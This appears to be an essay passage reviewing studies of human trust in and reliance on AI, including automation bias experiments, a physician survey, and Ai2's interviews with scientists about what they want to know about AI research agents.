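Researchers can use surveys to reach people who have never used a particular system and to find out what they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, combined a survey with an experiment involving 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most.

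This suggests that a little knowledge can increase overreliance, which would fit the writing-tool experiment by Rismani and colleagues. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in education, work and interests. The knowledge they measured was also about AI in general, not about where the aircraft system failed. The researchers did vary whether they described the adviser as highly competent, which affected how people used its advice. This is better evidence that information about a system changes reliance, though it doesn't show that people learned to recognise the system's mistakes.

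Doctors often report that opacity worries them. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 physicians in Germany. Of these, 75.7 percent were concerned about lack of transparency in AI decisions and 82.5 percent about liability for errors. Yet 89.8 percent saw AI as an aid to medical staff, and the median score for enthusiasm was 4 out of 5, so many of those concerned about opacity evidently still welcomed the technology.

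Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that doctors' concerns diminish as they become familiar with AI. Doctors who were familiar with AI were more enthusiastic, but each person answered the survey only once, and enthusiasts may be more likely to seek AI out. The answers date from February 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. About 61 percent of the respondents were radiologists, and two thirds had never used AI professionally, so most were giving their attitude to systems they had not relied on.

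Even when people have used a system, the trust they report is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Clinicians in Nairobi gave almost entirely positive feedback on AI Consult, but in the later trial they fully followed fewer than a fifth of its red alerts. The Greek teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh scores. Surveys also usually collect one answer about a system or about AI as a whole, while reliance can change from case to case.

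Interviews are more useful for finding out what people want to know. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds open models and research tools, interviewed 17 scientists. Their concerns covered validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several checked AI answers against the original publications instead of accepting a summary. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

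Checking the final answer would not reveal all of these problems. Ai2 argues that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. A list of omitted studies could help expose the kind of preference that went unnoticed in the farming experiment.

The participants were seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. They can't represent scientists in general, and what they asked for may not improve their decisions. But their requests are more specific than a wish for transparency. Developers could supply much of the requested information by recording the agent's actions, even if nobody could explain how the model inside it chose them.
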